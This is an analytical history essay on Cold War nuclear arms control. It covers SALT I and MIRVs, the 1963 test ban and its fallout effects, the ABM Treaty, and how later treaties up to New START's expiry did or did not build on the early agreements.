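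Missile warheads rose by more than half during the five years of the Interim Agreement. The total American stockpile, which also included short-range weapons, fell from 26,533 warheads in 1969 to 23,167 in 1987. The total does not show the increase because the United States was retiring thousands of battlefield weapons while it added warheads that could reach Soviet territory. In 1990, the country had more than 12,000 warheads on 1,875 missiles and bombers, an average of over six each, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Strategic Nuclear Forces* (2018).

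The yearly figures for the United States do not support Kieninger's claim that SALT I "spurred the arms race". The number of land-based warheads rose by 210 each year from 1970 to 1973. At two extra warheads per missile, the Air Force was converting 105 missiles a year, both before and after the signing in May 1972. The agreement did not change the pace of this programme. More than a third of the growth in missile warheads between 1969 and 1987 had already happened by the end of 1972.

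### Soviet MIRVs and the Vladivostok ceiling

The American lead in MIRVs lasted only a few years. The Soviet Union began full MIRV tests in the summer of 1973, deployed its first MIRVed missiles in 1974, and then added about 500 land-based warheads a year. Its missiles were larger than the American ones and could carry more. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig, 2008) describes this increase as central to the Soviet military build-up of the 1970s and notes that SALT I did not constrain it.

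By December 1987, according to Cochran, Arkin and Norris of the Natural Resources Defense Council, the Soviet Union had 6,846 warheads on land-based missiles and 3,287 on submarines. It had overtaken the United States in missile warheads, by roughly 10,100 to 8,300. The United States still led in total long-range weapons because it had many more bomber weapons. Some people had feared a much larger Soviet force. One American intelligence projection was for as many as 14,000 land-based warheads by the mid-1980s, more than twice the number that existed in 1987.

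Kissinger tried to limit MIRVs, which SALT I had not done, as soon as the Soviet Union was close to having its own. In May 1973 he proposed that the Soviet Union stop testing MIRVs on land-based missiles, when the United States already had them in its silos. Brezhnev flatly refused. Kissinger told a colleague that August that the American position was "so cynical that I'm embarrassed to put it forward". In March 1974 he offered to let the Soviet Union have more missiles in total if the United States could have more MIRVs, but Brezhnev insisted on equal numbers.

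In November 1974, Nixon's successor, Gerald Ford, met Brezhnev in Vladivostok, and they agreed on equal limits. Each side could have 2,400 long-range missiles and bombers, of which 1,320 could carry MIRVs. This was the first limit on MIRVs that the two countries had accepted, but like SALT I it counted launchers, so each missile could still carry any number of warheads.

The ceiling was also very high. The United States had refitted, or was refitting, 1,046 launchers with MIRVs, and it reportedly planned to put another 288 missiles on 12 new Trident submarines, according to Firmage and Henry's 1975 article *Vladivostok and Beyond*. The total was 1,334, so the Americans would have had to give up at most 14 missiles. Firmage and Henry calculated that the Soviet Union could raise its land-based warheads from 1,410 to 6,700 or more by 1985 without breaking the limit, which is close to what it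 did. The two governments never turned the Vladivostok terms into a treaty under Ford because they could not agree on how to count American cruise missiles and the Soviet Backfire bomber.

### What the Pentagon asked for in return

American military leaders attached conditions to their support for SALT I, as they had for the test ban in 1963. Melvin Laird, Nixon's Secretary of Defense, told Congress in June 1972 that he could back the agreements only if it also paid for new weapons, including the Trident submarine, the B-1 bomber and a long-range submarine-launched cruise missile. (A cruise missile flies through the atmosphere like a small pilotless aircraft.) The Joint Chiefs asked for assurances on modernisation, research and intelligence that closely resembled the 1963 safeguards.

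Kieninger thinks the Interim Agreement forced the administration to put more money into strategic weapons. The bargain certainly made these programmes harder for Congress to cut, but the Pentagon had been planning both Trident and the B-1 before the talks ended. White House officials wrote in the notes for the signing that they "had no ongoing program but MIRV" in offensive weapons, did not intend to build more land-based missiles, and did not expect new submarine missiles until the 1980s. The freeze therefore blocked nothing the United States was about to build, and Trident went to sea in 1979, roughly on its old schedule.

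Cruise missiles are a better example of arms competition that the Interim Agreement permitted. The agreement did not mention them, Laird asked for one within weeks of the signing, and three years later disputes over them were delaying the next treaty.

Officials sometimes defended such programmes as bargaining chips. In 1974 Kissinger privately considered trading away the B-1 or Trident for Soviet limits on MIRVs, but he never did.

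### Whether it was a mistake or a choice

Kieninger calls all this the "MIRV mistake". In his account, Nixon and Kissinger hoped MIRVs would restore American superiority and misjudged how quickly the Soviet Union would develop its own. Michael Krepon, who co-founded the Stimson Center, a security think tank, disagrees in Arms Control Wonk's *Retrospectives on MIRVing in the First Nuclear Age* (2016). He thinks Kissinger and every other key participant knew what would follow, including many more warheads and vulnerable silos, and preferred it to giving up MIRVs.

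Kissinger himself provided the best-known evidence that failing to ban MIRVs was a mistake. After Vladivostok he told reporters he wished he had "thought through the implications of a MIRVed world" more carefully in 1969 and 1970. Krepon thinks this lacked candour, and documents from the time support him. In June 1969 Lawrence Lynn, a member of Kissinger's staff, sent him a simple calculation. If the Soviets put eight warheads on each of 400 SS-9s, they could aim 3,200 accurate warheads at the Minuteman force, and so "a MIRV ban looks good". That same week Kissinger learned that the CIA had found the first signs of a Soviet MIRV programme. He called this a "massive problem" because it would make a ban harder to resist. McCloy's committee explained the danger to him again in December 1970.

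Most of these documents appear in Kieninger's own paper, but they fit Krepon's conclusion better than Kieninger's. Kissinger may not have thought as hard about MIRVs as he later wished, but nobody had kept the implications from him.

Kieninger's argument about timing needs a separate test. In June 1972 Kissinger told senators that the American lead in warheads would last for the five years of the agreement even if the Soviets deployed MIRVs. The following March he warned of "an unbelievable strategic problem". His forecast to the senators was probably correct, although the later warning suggests that events had surprised him. If we start from Haig's generous figure of 3,700 Soviet warheads and add 500 a year from 1974, the Soviet Union would have had about 5,700 at the end of 1977, when the United States had more than 7,700. The Soviets overtook the Americans in missile warheads only later.

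If Kissinger misjudged anything, it was probably how accurate Soviet missiles would become. In *A New Approach to Arms Control*, an essay he published in *Time* after leaving office, he recalled doubting that they would be accurate enough to threaten American silos in the foreseeable future. McCloy's committee had told the White House that they might be by the end of 1972. The threat did emerge, but after 1972.

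Laird never called the decision a mistake. In a 1985 passage that Krepon quotes, he wrote that MIRVs were a cheap way to modernise the missile force and "the only feasible option" when many in Congress were hostile to defence spending. This supports Krepon, since it describes a deliberate choice. But Laird had more doubts at the time than he later admitted. According to Kieninger, he acknowledged in June 1969 that a MIRV ban was in the American interest, but changed his mind by September.

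The original military reason for MIRVs also weakened because the ABM Treaty kept Soviet missile defences small, but the Air Force and Navy went on installing MIRVs. Krepon attributes this to the continued growth of the Soviet missile force and to American planners' desire for enough warheads to attack Soviet military targets, including missile silos. Neither motive depended on missile defences, so the treaty could not remove them.

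William Hyland, one of Kissinger's closest aides, gave the most balanced account of the three. He wrote in 1987 that refusing to ban MIRVs was "the key decision in the entire history of SALT I" and that it damaged American security. But he doubted that Nixon and Kissinger could have got both a MIRV ban and tight limits on missile defence past the Pentagon and then persuaded the Soviets to accept them. Hyland had reason to be kind to his former superiors, and the Senate's 72 to 6 vote suggests that a President who wanted a ban would have had allies. Still, the Pentagon's opposition was real, and Nixon did not want to fight it.

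Soviet willingness to accept a ban on tests is the hardest part to judge. The negotiator who spoke to WGBH said senior Soviet officials had told him they believed their government would have agreed, even though a ban would have left the Americans with a tested weapon and the Soviets without one. Garthoff, however, thought a ban was barely possible when the talks began and virtually impossible after 1970. He concluded from his conversations with Soviet negotiators that the leadership in Moscow had never decided the question, because no American offer had required it to.

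## The view that the treaties restrained what they covered

Defenders of the test ban and SALT I focus on the weapons and tests the treaties covered. The results there are better than in the competition the treaties left open, which critics emphasize. The United States and the Soviet Union never again tested nuclear weapons in the open air, and neither completed more than one site for shooting down long-range missiles while the ABM Treaty lasted. The launcher freeze also held, though it may only have matched what the Soviet Union already planned. It is hard to show that the treaties caused any of this.

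### Fallout after 1963

The best figures on fallout come from *Exposures to the public from man-made sources of radiation* (2000), by UNSCEAR, a United Nations committee on radiation. The committee compared the yield of each year's open-air tests with the amount of strontium-90 that monitoring stations measured falling to the ground. Strontium-90 collects in bones and teeth because it behaves like calcium in the body.

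| | Yield of open-air tests, all countries (megatons) | Strontium-90 deposited, northern hemisphere (petabecquerels) |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | 0 | 38.9 |
| 1960 | 0.07 | 9.7 |
| 1961 | 86.5 | 13.0 |
| 1962 | 170.4 | 53.4 |
| 1963 | 0 | 97.0 |
| 1964 | 0.02 | 61.3 |
| 1965 | 0.04 | 28.6 |
| 1967 | 3.2 | 6.2 |

Strontium fallout peaked in 1963 and dropped by 94 per cent over the next four years. The peak came after the superpowers had stopped testing in the atmosphere, because debris from large explosions rises into the stratosphere and takes about a year on average to come down.

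However, fallout would have dropped in 1964 even without the treaty, so long as neither side resumed open-air testing. The last American open-air test was in November 1962 and the last Soviet one was on 25 December, more than seven months before anyone signed the treaty. Kimball and Boese recount that Kennedy had also promised in June 1963 not to test in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not.

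The United States and the Soviet Union had already tried to stop testing without a treaty. During the informal pause that began in late 1958, strontium fallout fell by three quarters between 1959 and 1960. After the pause collapsed, the two countries set off about 257 megatons in 16 months, more than half the total yield of all open-air tests ever conducted. Nothing like that happened after the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963. The treaty's main achievement was probably to make a second pause last.

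Children's teeth show the same decline. In milk teeth collected in St. Louis, average strontium-90 halved within four years of the ban, according to the History News Network. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Incisors in the heartland* reports sharp reductions in six European countries. Froidevaux and Haldimann (2008), in *Plutonium from Above-Ground Nuclear Tests in Milk Teeth*, attribute the decline in airborne fallout after 1963 to the treaty, absorption by living things and radioactive decay. Decay can't have mattered much for strontium-90, which loses only about 9 per cent of its radioactivity in four years.

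Carbon-14 lasts far longer, with a half-life of about 5,700 years. The tests nearly doubled the amount in the atmosphere by 1963, according to *Radiocarbon Tracers in Toxicology and Medicine*, and the level returned to its earlier value only in 2018–19. *Atmospheric Radiocarbon for the Period 1950–2019* (Hua, Turnbull and colleagues, 2021) dates the northern peak to 1963–64 and describes a roughly exponential fall since. The treaty stopped the two largest sources of new carbon-14 but could not remove what was already in the atmosphere. Oceans and plants took up much of the extra carbon-14, and carbon from fossil fuels diluted the rest.

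Some accounts credit the treaty with too much. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2017) says the treaty greatly reduced the exposure of people downwind of the Nevada test site. But 83 of the 86 atmospheric tests there had taken place by 1958, so most of that improvement came before the treaty.

France and China, which had not signed the 1963 test ban, later exploded another 31 megatons in the open air. From 1968, Chinese tests were the main source of new strontium fallout in the northern hemisphere. Even so, UNSCEAR estimates that the average person's yearly dose from all past tests fell from 0.11 millisieverts in 1963 to less than 0.006 in the 1990s. Natural background radiation is about 2.4 millisieverts a year, so even at its peak, fallout added only about a twentieth to the average dose. People near the test sites received much more.

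### How many deaths the ban avoided

*Some Unintended Fallout from Defense Policy* (Meyers 2021) gives the largest estimate of lives saved. Meyers compared death rates in American counties that received different amounts of fallout from the Nevada tests of 1951–58, and concluded that those tests killed between roughly 88,000 and 280,000 people within ten years. The tests had a combined yield of 992 kilotons, compared with 34,328 kilotons for underground tests in Nevada after 1963, about 35 times as much. If the underground tests would have done the same harm per kiloton in the open air, the treaty saved between 3 million and 9.7 million American lives.

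That calculation is too rough to rely on. Quartz's *US nuclear tests killed far more civilians than we knew* (2017) reported that an earlier draft put the figure at 11.7 to 24 million. Meyers points out that the tests probably grew larger because they were underground, and that public opposition would probably have ended open-air testing in Nevada anyway. The starting figure is also high. An earlier estimate that Meyers cites attributes to the Nevada tests about 49,000 cases of thyroid cancer, which is rarely fatal, and up to 12,000 deaths from other cancers. Multiplying those 12,000 deaths by 35 gives about 400,000.

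Starting instead from the worldwide dose, von Hippel (2022) estimates in *The Long-Term Global Health Burden from Nuclear Weapon Test Explosions* that carbon-14 from all 440 megatons of open-air testing will cause 1.3 to 5.2 million serious illnesses, mostly cancers, over thousands of years, or about 3,000 to 12,000 per megaton. At that rate, if countries had conducted their 90 megatons of underground tests in the open air, they would have caused about 270,000 to 1.1 million more illnesses. About half of such cancers are currently fatal.

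These figures are based on the assumption that tiny doses do harm in proportion to their size. Nobody can check this directly, and von Hippel acknowledges that the extra cases will never show up in health statistics. The figures also depend on how much testing the treaty prevented. At the pace of 1961–62, the superpowers would have exploded another 90 megatons in the air in less than nine months. It seems plausible that the treaty prevented hundreds of thousands of deaths, spread over many generations. It would have prevented millions only if the superpowers would otherwise have kept up that pace for years.

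### Smaller explosions and lost experiments

Testing shrank when measured by total explosive yield, which is the best reply to critics who count explosions and conclude that testing simply moved underground. The health argument also depends on yield.

| | Open-air tests | Underground tests |
|---|---|---|
| Number, all countries | 543 | 1,876 |
| Total yield | 440 megatons | 90 megatons |
| Average yield | 810 kilotons | 48 kilotons |
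| Largest | 50 megatons | less than 10 megatons |

The Soviet Union accounts for much of the difference, having tested 247 megatons in the open air and 38 underground. But total yield is a poor measure of military progress, because designers mostly wanted smaller warheads.

The treaty did end the testing of very large bombs. The superpowers carried out 24 open-air tests of four megatons or more, all by the end of 1962. These included a Soviet test of 50 megatons in 1961 and four more of 19 to 24 megatons the following year. The largest American underground test, on the Alaskan island of Amchitka in 1971, was below five megatons. A Soviet underground test in 1973 was somewhere between 1.5 and 10 megatons.

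The loss of high-altitude tests mattered more, because early missile defences used nuclear explosions to destroy incoming warheads. The American Spartan interceptor was designed to do this above the atmosphere, mainly with X-rays. Engineers tested its warhead underground at Amchitka, but they could not test there how the explosion would affect the rest of the defence. A nuclear blast at high altitude strips electrons from the surrounding air, which can blind radars, and sends out an electromagnetic pulse that damages electronics far away. In July 1962 an American explosion about 400 kilometres above the Pacific disrupted street lighting in Hawaii and damaged several satellites. That autumn the Soviet Union exploded three 300-kiloton devices at high altitude.

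After 1963 neither country could repeat these experiments, so neither could be sure that its radars would keep working once its own interceptors began to explode. The Joint Chiefs had worried about this problem, and American opponents of missile defence used it as an argument in the late 1960s. The lack of testing made defences harder to trust, but it did not stop either government from building them.

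### Whether the ban slowed the spread of nuclear weapons

Rhodes argues that the treaty slowed proliferation by making tests more expensive. Unlike a test on a tower, an underground test needs a deep shaft or tunnel sealed well enough to hold in the debris. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, Rhodes adds that a country without tests would struggle to develop the high-yield warheads that ballistic missiles need.

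The treaty could not make testing harder for countries that refused to sign it. China exploded its first bomb in October 1964, 14 months after the signing in Moscow, and went on testing in the open air until 1980. France carried out 13 underground tests in Algeria, then moved to the Pacific and tested in the open air until 1974. The French programme suggests that a new nuclear power could test underground, but also that open-air tests were more attractive for developing hydrogen bombs.

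Countries that signed could still acquire nuclear weapons. India conducted its first test underground in 1974. The United Nations' *Ending Nuclear Testing* notes that Israel and South Africa built weapons without any publicly known test. Simple fission bombs don't necessarily need testing, so the cost of tests did little to stop a government that was content with them.

The claim is more convincing for advanced weapons. Of the early signatories that had no nuclear weapons in 1963, only India later announced a hydrogen bomb test, in 1998, and experts still dispute whether it worked as planned. Kennedy warned in March 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but far fewer did. Most of that difference probably comes from American alliances and the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, in which countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them. Rhodes credits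 the two treaties together, which makes it impossible to separate the test ban's share.

The ban also seems to have influenced countries outside it. No country has tested in the open air since 1980, and North Korea, which never joined the treaty, has tested only underground.

### Missile defences planned and built

In March 1969 Nixon announced Safeguard, a system of 12 sites meant mainly to protect American missile silos. By the time he signed the ABM Treaty, work had begun on two, in North Dakota and Montana. The treaty allowed only one site at a missile field, so the Pentagon stopped work in Montana. Congress never paid for the other permitted site, around Washington. The Soviet Union already had a missile defence around Moscow.

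| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Sites before the treaty | 12 planned, 2 begun | 1, at Moscow |
| Sites allowed in 1972 | 2 | 2 |
| Sites allowed from 1974 | 1 | 1 |
| Most sites completed | 1 | 1 |
| Launchers at that site | 100 | 64, later 100 |

The site in North Dakota cost about $6 billion and became fully operational on 1 October 1975. The House of Representatives voted to close it the next day, and the Army shut it down in early 1976.

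Congress had been turning against Safeguard from the start, so the treaty may not explain all of the gap between 12 sites and one. In August 1969 an amendment to stop Safeguard failed in the Senate on a 50–50 tie. The next year senators refused to pay for the part meant to defend the whole country against a small Chinese attack, leaving only the sites that protected silos. Nixon's officials kept the programme going partly by telling senators that the administration needed something to trade in the SALT talks, so the talks may have prolonged Safeguard before the treaty limited it.

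The closure in 1976 is also weak evidence of constraint, because the treaty allowed the site to stay open. Defenders can reply that the treaty made closure sensible, because it limited the site to a hundred interceptors, too few to protect the silos once the Soviet Union had thousands of accurate warheads. Even so, the United States would probably have stopped well short of 12 sites without any agreement. The treaty brought that decision sooner and made it harder for a later president to resume building.

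The Soviet case is better evidence that the limit mattered. The Soviet Union modernised its Moscow system in the 1980s and increased the number of launchers from 64 to 100, the maximum allowed. It may well have wanted more, since it built up to the limit and stopped there.

### Whether less defence meant fewer warheads

The ABM Treaty was also supposed to restrain offensive weapons. If a country wants to be able to destroy 100 targets and its rival has 100 interceptors that each stop one warhead, the country needs 200 warheads. If the rival might build 1,200 interceptors, a cautious planner will start adding warheads well before those interceptors exist, because new missiles take years to develop.

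American planners behaved much like this in the 1960s. They worried about the defences around Moscow and about a second network, the Tallinn line, which some analysts thought could shoot down missiles across much of the Soviet Union but which turned out to be a defence against aircraft. These fears helped to justify MIRVs. The ABM Treaty addressed the fears by capping interceptors and by forbidding either side to give its air defences the ability to stop long-range missiles.

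Even a small missile defence could affect offensive weapons. Britain's submarines carried too few missiles to be sure of getting through Moscow's defences, which were within the treaty's limits, so Britain spent about £1 billion on Chevaline, a system of decoys and hardened warheads. A larger Soviet system would presumably have pushed Britain, France and China to do more.

The United States, though, kept adding warheads after the treaty limited the missile defenses they were meant to overcome. American missile warheads increased by 2,726 between 1972 and 1977, while Moscow had 64 interceptors. Even if every interceptor had destroyed a warhead, the increase was more than 40 times what the Americans needed to replace those losses. They had other reasons to add warheads, including the growing number of Soviet military targets.

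American negotiators did not expect the ABM Treaty to be enough. NTI's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks Treaty (SALT I)* records their formal statement that the United States might have grounds to withdraw if the two sides did not agree on fuller limits to offensive arms within five years. The deadline passed in 1977 with no such agreement, but the United States did not withdraw. The treaty may have prevented an even larger build-up by ruling out nationwide defences, but a build-up still took place.

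### The Krasnoyarsk radar and Reagan's space defences

In 1983 American satellites photographed a very large radar under construction north of Krasnoyarsk, in central Siberia. The treaty required new early-warning radars to be on a country's borders and face outwards. This radar was hundreds of kilometres inland and faced north-east across Soviet territory. The rule existed because big radars were the slowest part of a missile defence to build. A country that already had suitable radars inland could add interceptors fairly quickly, leaving its rival little time to respond.

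Soviet officials insisted for years that the radar was for tracking satellites. In October 1989 the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted that it broke the treaty, and the Soviet Union dismantled it. The Soviets seem to have chosen the inland site because one radar there could fill a gap in missile warning more cheaply than building on the remote Arctic coast. They had not finished the radar or placed any interceptors around it.

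The Krasnoyarsk radar was a serious violation, so compliance with the treaty was not perfect. National technical means detected the radar years before it would have been useful, although getting it removed took six years. The radar did not give the Soviet Union a nationwide defence, so it is only weak evidence against the claim that the treaty kept defences small.

The best test of that claim came from the United States. In March 1983 President Reagan proposed a missile defence, which became the Strategic Defense Initiative, that would rely partly on weapons in space. The treaty banned developing or testing such weapons. In 1985 Reagan's officials announced a new interpretation that would have permitted tests of defences using new technologies, such as lasers. Senator Sam Nunn, who chaired the Armed Services Committee from 1987, rejected the new interpretation after studying the negotiating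 record, and Congress refused to fund tests that went beyond the traditional one.

Here a president wanted to do something the treaty prohibited, and Congress used the treaty to stop him. This is clearer evidence of restraint than the Safeguard case. But the technology was far from ready, so the treaty probably delayed experiments rather than a working defence. Fifteen years after leaving the treaty in 2002, the United States had 44 interceptors against long-range missiles, fewer than half the number the treaty had allowed at a single site. Cost and technical difficulty seem to have limited American defences at least as much as the treaty did.

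## The view that narrow agreements led to deeper ones

One can accept that the LTBT and SALT I limited very little and still value them for what came later. Kennedy defended the test ban this way in July 1963, calling it "an important first step", and Kimball and Boese regard it as a precedent for later disarmament treaties. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I Interim Agreement Fact Sheet* (2022), the launcher freeze prepared the way for the first cuts in nuclear arsenals. In fact, the American stockpile had been shrinking since the late 1960s without any treaty. But the broader argument is plausible. From 1972 the American and Soviet governments practised counting and checking each other's weapons, so when they wanted deep cuts they already knew a good deal about how to arrange them.

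### Complaints, satellites and negotiators

The ABM Treaty created the Standing Consultative Commission, which the Interim Agreement also relied on. Its two delegations met in Geneva at least twice a year and kept their discussions private, so either government could correct a mistake without publicly backing down.

The commission settled some real disputes. In 1973 and 1974 the Americans noticed that the Soviets were running an air-defence radar during missile tests, although the ABM Treaty forbade testing air defences against long-range missiles. The Americans complained in the commission in 1975, and the activity soon stopped. The Soviets objected to the large shelters that the US Air Force was putting over Minuteman silos while it strengthened them, because the shelters hid the silos from Soviet satellites. The Air Force then made the shelters much smaller.

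The commission did less well when the two sides disagreed about what a rule meant, as with the SS-19, or when one side stonewalled, as with the Krasnoyarsk radar. Still, its record had some influence. In September 1979, while senators were considering the next treaty, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee questioned the current and former American commissioners about that record in closed session. Each later missile treaty had a similar body under a new name.

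The promise not to interfere with national technical means also survived, in nearly the same words. It had always had a gap, because the ban on deliberate concealment in Article V of the Interim Agreement, in *SALT I* (1972), did not require either side to change its existing construction or overhaul practices. A shipyard that already built submarines under a roof could continue to do so. Later treaties added limits on coding the radio signals from test missiles, which each side used to learn what the other was testing. SALT II restricted such coding, and START I banned nearly all of it.

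Negotiators also moved from treaty to treaty. Viktor Karpov worked on SALT I, then led the Soviet delegation at the end of SALT II and again in the START talks. Nitze also negotiated SALT I, and later led the first American delegation to the talks on medium-range missiles. At the Reykjavik summit in 1986, he spent a night working through missile cuts with the chief of the Soviet General Staff. But between SALT I and the medium-range missile talks he campaigned against SALT II, so his experience had not made him a reliable supporter of arms control.

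### From counting launchers to counting warheads

The best evidence for this view is that the two countries gradually learned to limit warheads. SALT II, which Carter and Brezhnev signed in June 1979, put the Vladivostok ceilings into a treaty. It also lowered the overall limit to 2,250 launchers and bombers by the end of 1981 and counted bombers with long-range cruise missiles against the limit on MIRVs.

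Since only flight tests revealed MIRVs, the negotiators counted missiles by type. If a country had ever tested a type of missile with MIRVs, every missile of that type counted as MIRVed. The Soviet Union even agreed to count all the silos in two Ukrainian missile fields as MIRVed, although some held single-warhead missiles.

SALT II also stopped either side from putting more warheads on an existing land-based missile than it had already tested on that missile. For the Soviet SS-18, a successor to the SS-9, the limit was ten, though American analysts thought it could lift 20 or 30. The Soviet Union had 308 SS-18 silos, so the rule allowed it 3,080 warheads on those missiles instead of 6,160 or more. This partly closed the gap left by SALT I, which had limited missile launchers but not the number of warheads on each missile.

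The treaty also required the Soviet Union to disclose how many weapons it had. During SALT I, the negotiators had used American figures for both sides, and a Soviet general reportedly asked an American delegate not to discuss Soviet weapons in front of Soviet civilians. In 1979 the United States declared 2,283 launchers and bombers and the Soviet Union 2,504, so the Soviets would have had to give up 254 to reach the lower ceiling. The two sides agreed to update these figures at each session of the commission, and under *SALT II* (1979) they would also use it to notify each other of new types of heavy bomber.

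SALT II never came into force, because Carter asked the Senate to put it aside after the invasion of Afghanistan, but both governments kept to most of its limits until Reagan deliberately exceeded one in November 1986. Its method of counting carried over into START I, which George H. W. Bush and Gorbachev signed in July 1991. START I assigned a number of warheads to each type of missile and capped the total. It gave each side seven years to come down, in three stages, to 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers.

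| | What it limited | New ways of checking |
|---|---|---|
| Interim Agreement (1972) | launchers | satellites, with a promise not to interfere |
| SALT II (1979) | launchers, and warheads per type of missile | exchanged totals |
| INF Treaty (1987) | land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km, all banned | inspectors at missile bases and factories |
| START I (1991) | warheads, at a set number per type of missile | inspectors who could look at the front end of a missile |
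| New START (2010) | the warheads actually on each missile | inspectors who checked the declared number on a missile they chose |

Progress was uneven, and even the deepest agreements let the two countries deploy more bombs than the treaties counted. START I counted a bomber without long-range cruise missiles as one warhead, however many bombs it carried, and New START counted every bomber that way. Neither country built many new bombers to take advantage of these rules.

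### The test treaties of 1974 and 1996

Nixon and Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in July 1974. It banned underground tests above 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. The limit was loose, since each Poseidon warhead yielded only about 40 kilotons. The negotiators reused SALT's promise not to interfere with monitoring but left out its ban on concealment. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984) objected that either side could legally hide everything about a test, for instance by exploding the device in a cavity to muffle the shock.

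Neither country ratified the treaty for 16 years, though both promised to observe it. Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?* recounts that it was stuck in the Senate under Reagan while people argued about Soviet cheating. Heritage counted 15 Soviet tests since 1978 that looked well above 150 kilotons on American instruments. But the estimates were uncertain by a factor of two, so a 150-kiloton explosion could look like a 300-kiloton one. The rock under the main Soviet site also carried shock waves better than the rock in Nevada, which made Soviet explosions look larger than they were.

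The American government wanted to measure the yield of each explosion directly by lowering a cable into the ground nearby. Moscow refused in the early 1980s, but in August and September 1988, when Gorbachev was in power, each country let the other's scientists measure one of its tests this way. The results supported those who thought the Soviets had roughly kept to the limit, and the treaty came into force in 1990 with a new protocol on inspections.

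Heritage argued that the treaty constrained the United States because designers of warheads for two new missiles, the MX and Trident II, had to use older designs when they could no longer test new ones at full power. Heritage wanted to end the treaty, so it had a reason to stress its drawbacks. But its argument is still some evidence that a narrow follow-up agreement constrained weapon design in a way the LTBT had not.

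The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) of 1996 repeats the 1963 LTBT's ban on "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion" and extends it to every environment. It also provides for a worldwide network of monitoring stations and for inspections at short notice. The governments that negotiated it had mostly stopped testing already. The last Soviet test was in 1990 and the last American one in 1992, while France and China finished their final series in 1996. The CTBT came thirty-three years after the LTBT, and the loss of public pressure after 1963 may have been one reason for the delay.

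### Whether the early treaties caused the later cuts

The INF Treaty, which Reagan and Gorbachev signed in December 1987, was the first agreement to eliminate a class of nuclear missiles. By June 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 of them and the United States 846. But the treaty came 24 years after the LTBT, and the world's nuclear stockpile had roughly doubled in between.

*Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the number of nuclear warheads fell 83 per cent, from a peak of about 70,300 in 1986 to about 12,187 at the start of 2026. Kristensen and colleagues write that the overwhelming majority of this reduction happened in the 1990s. Officials nevertheless often credit it to recent arms control agreements.

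The timing of the cuts is hard to reconcile with the view that the commission, satellites and experienced negotiators from SALT produced them. All three were available in November 1983, when the Soviet delegation walked out of the INF talks because new American missiles were arriving in Europe. The Soviet leadership was what changed. Gorbachev, who took power in March 1985, inherited a weak economy and strongly wanted to spend less on the military. He accepted terms that his predecessors had rejected for decades.

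Inspections are the clearest example. In September 1986 the Soviet Union agreed, at a European conference in Stockholm, to let foreign inspectors onto its territory to observe military exercises. A year later it was ready to accept them at missile sites too. By then some American officials were nervous about inspections, and in August 1987 the United States dropped its demand to inspect almost anywhere at short notice, partly because Soviet inspectors would have had the same right in America.

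The United States and the Soviet Union had almost no practice with inspectors when the INF talks began, because SALT I had done little to prepare them. According to the State Department narrative in Atomic Archive, "intensive research" before 1972 went into how to verify an agreement without access to the other side's territory.

START I was quick to verify mainly because of the INF Treaty. The United States set up an inspection agency in January 1988, and INF inspections began that July, a month after the treaty came into force. When START I came into force in December 1994, the same agency had more than six years of experience, and START inspections began within about three months. SALT II contributed definitions, the method of counting by type and the habit of exchanging data to START. Even so, the START talks took nine years, including a break of more than a year.

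The benefit of experience with earlier agreements is easier to see in later ones. American and Russian negotiators finished New START in about a year, largely because they could adapt the definitions and inspection procedures of START I. By 2020, inspectors had made 328 visits under New START. In September 2022, Russia declared 1,549 long-range warheads, one below the limit, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Weapons*. In 1987, the Soviet Union had more than 10,000 on its missiles alone.

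The United States and the Soviet Union made some of their largest cuts without a treaty or inspections to verify them. In September 1991 Bush announced that the United States would withdraw nearly all its short-range nuclear weapons from ships and from bases abroad, and Gorbachev responded with similar measures eight days later. The American stockpile fell from about 19,000 warheads in 1991 to about 11,500 in 1993, before START I came into force. The two presidents had signed START I in July 1991, which may have made them more willing to trust each other, but the end of the Cold War seems enough to explain the cuts.

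START I became more useful after the Soviet Union collapsed, which left Soviet long-range missiles in Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. In May 1992 the three countries agreed to join the treaty and give up nuclear weapons. The treaty supplied the inspections and the procedures for destroying launchers.

I think the early agreements affected how the cuts were organised much more than whether they happened. Without SALT, Gorbachev could still have agreed to destroy missiles. But he and Reagan would probably have needed longer to settle the details, and the Soviet Union broke up only five months after the signing of START I.

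### How the treaties ended

The later, deeper agreements mostly proved less durable than the earlier, narrower ones. We might expect the reverse if these agreements had built up lasting cooperation.

| | In force | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| LTBT | since 1963 | still in force |
| ABM Treaty | 1972–2002 | the United States withdrew |
| INF Treaty | 1988–2019 | the United States withdrew, accusing Russia of a violation |
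| START I | 1994–2009 | expired on schedule |
| CTBT | never | Russia revoked its ratification in 2023 |
| New START | 2011–2026 | expired without a replacement |

The end of the ABM Treaty also led Russia to abandon START II, a more ambitious agreement signed in January 1993. START II would have banned MIRVs on all land-based missiles, which SALT I had failed to do. Russia's parliament approved START II in 2000 on condition that the ABM Treaty survived. The United States left the ABM Treaty on 13 June 2002, and Russia declared the next day that it was no longer bound by START II.

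The dispute over the INF Treaty showed how little a commission can do once a government has decided to break the rules. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. The treaty's commission met in 2016 and 2017 without settling the matter, and Russia continued to deny the violation. Inspections could not help either, because the treaty allowed them only until 2001.

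Russia's 2023 revocation of its CTBT ratification had less practical effect, since the treaty was not in force. The US Senate had rejected it in 1999, and Russian leaders said they were only matching the American position. Russia remained a signatory and did not resume testing.

New START weakened before it expired. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, a year into its full-scale war in Ukraine, and stopped exchanging data, though it promised to keep to the limits. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) points out that the treaty's expiry removed the last official source on both countries' deployed weapons. The expiry also ended the treaty's ban on interfering with satellites. Both countries still have their satellites, but without inspectors they again face the problem that SALT II tried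 to solve.

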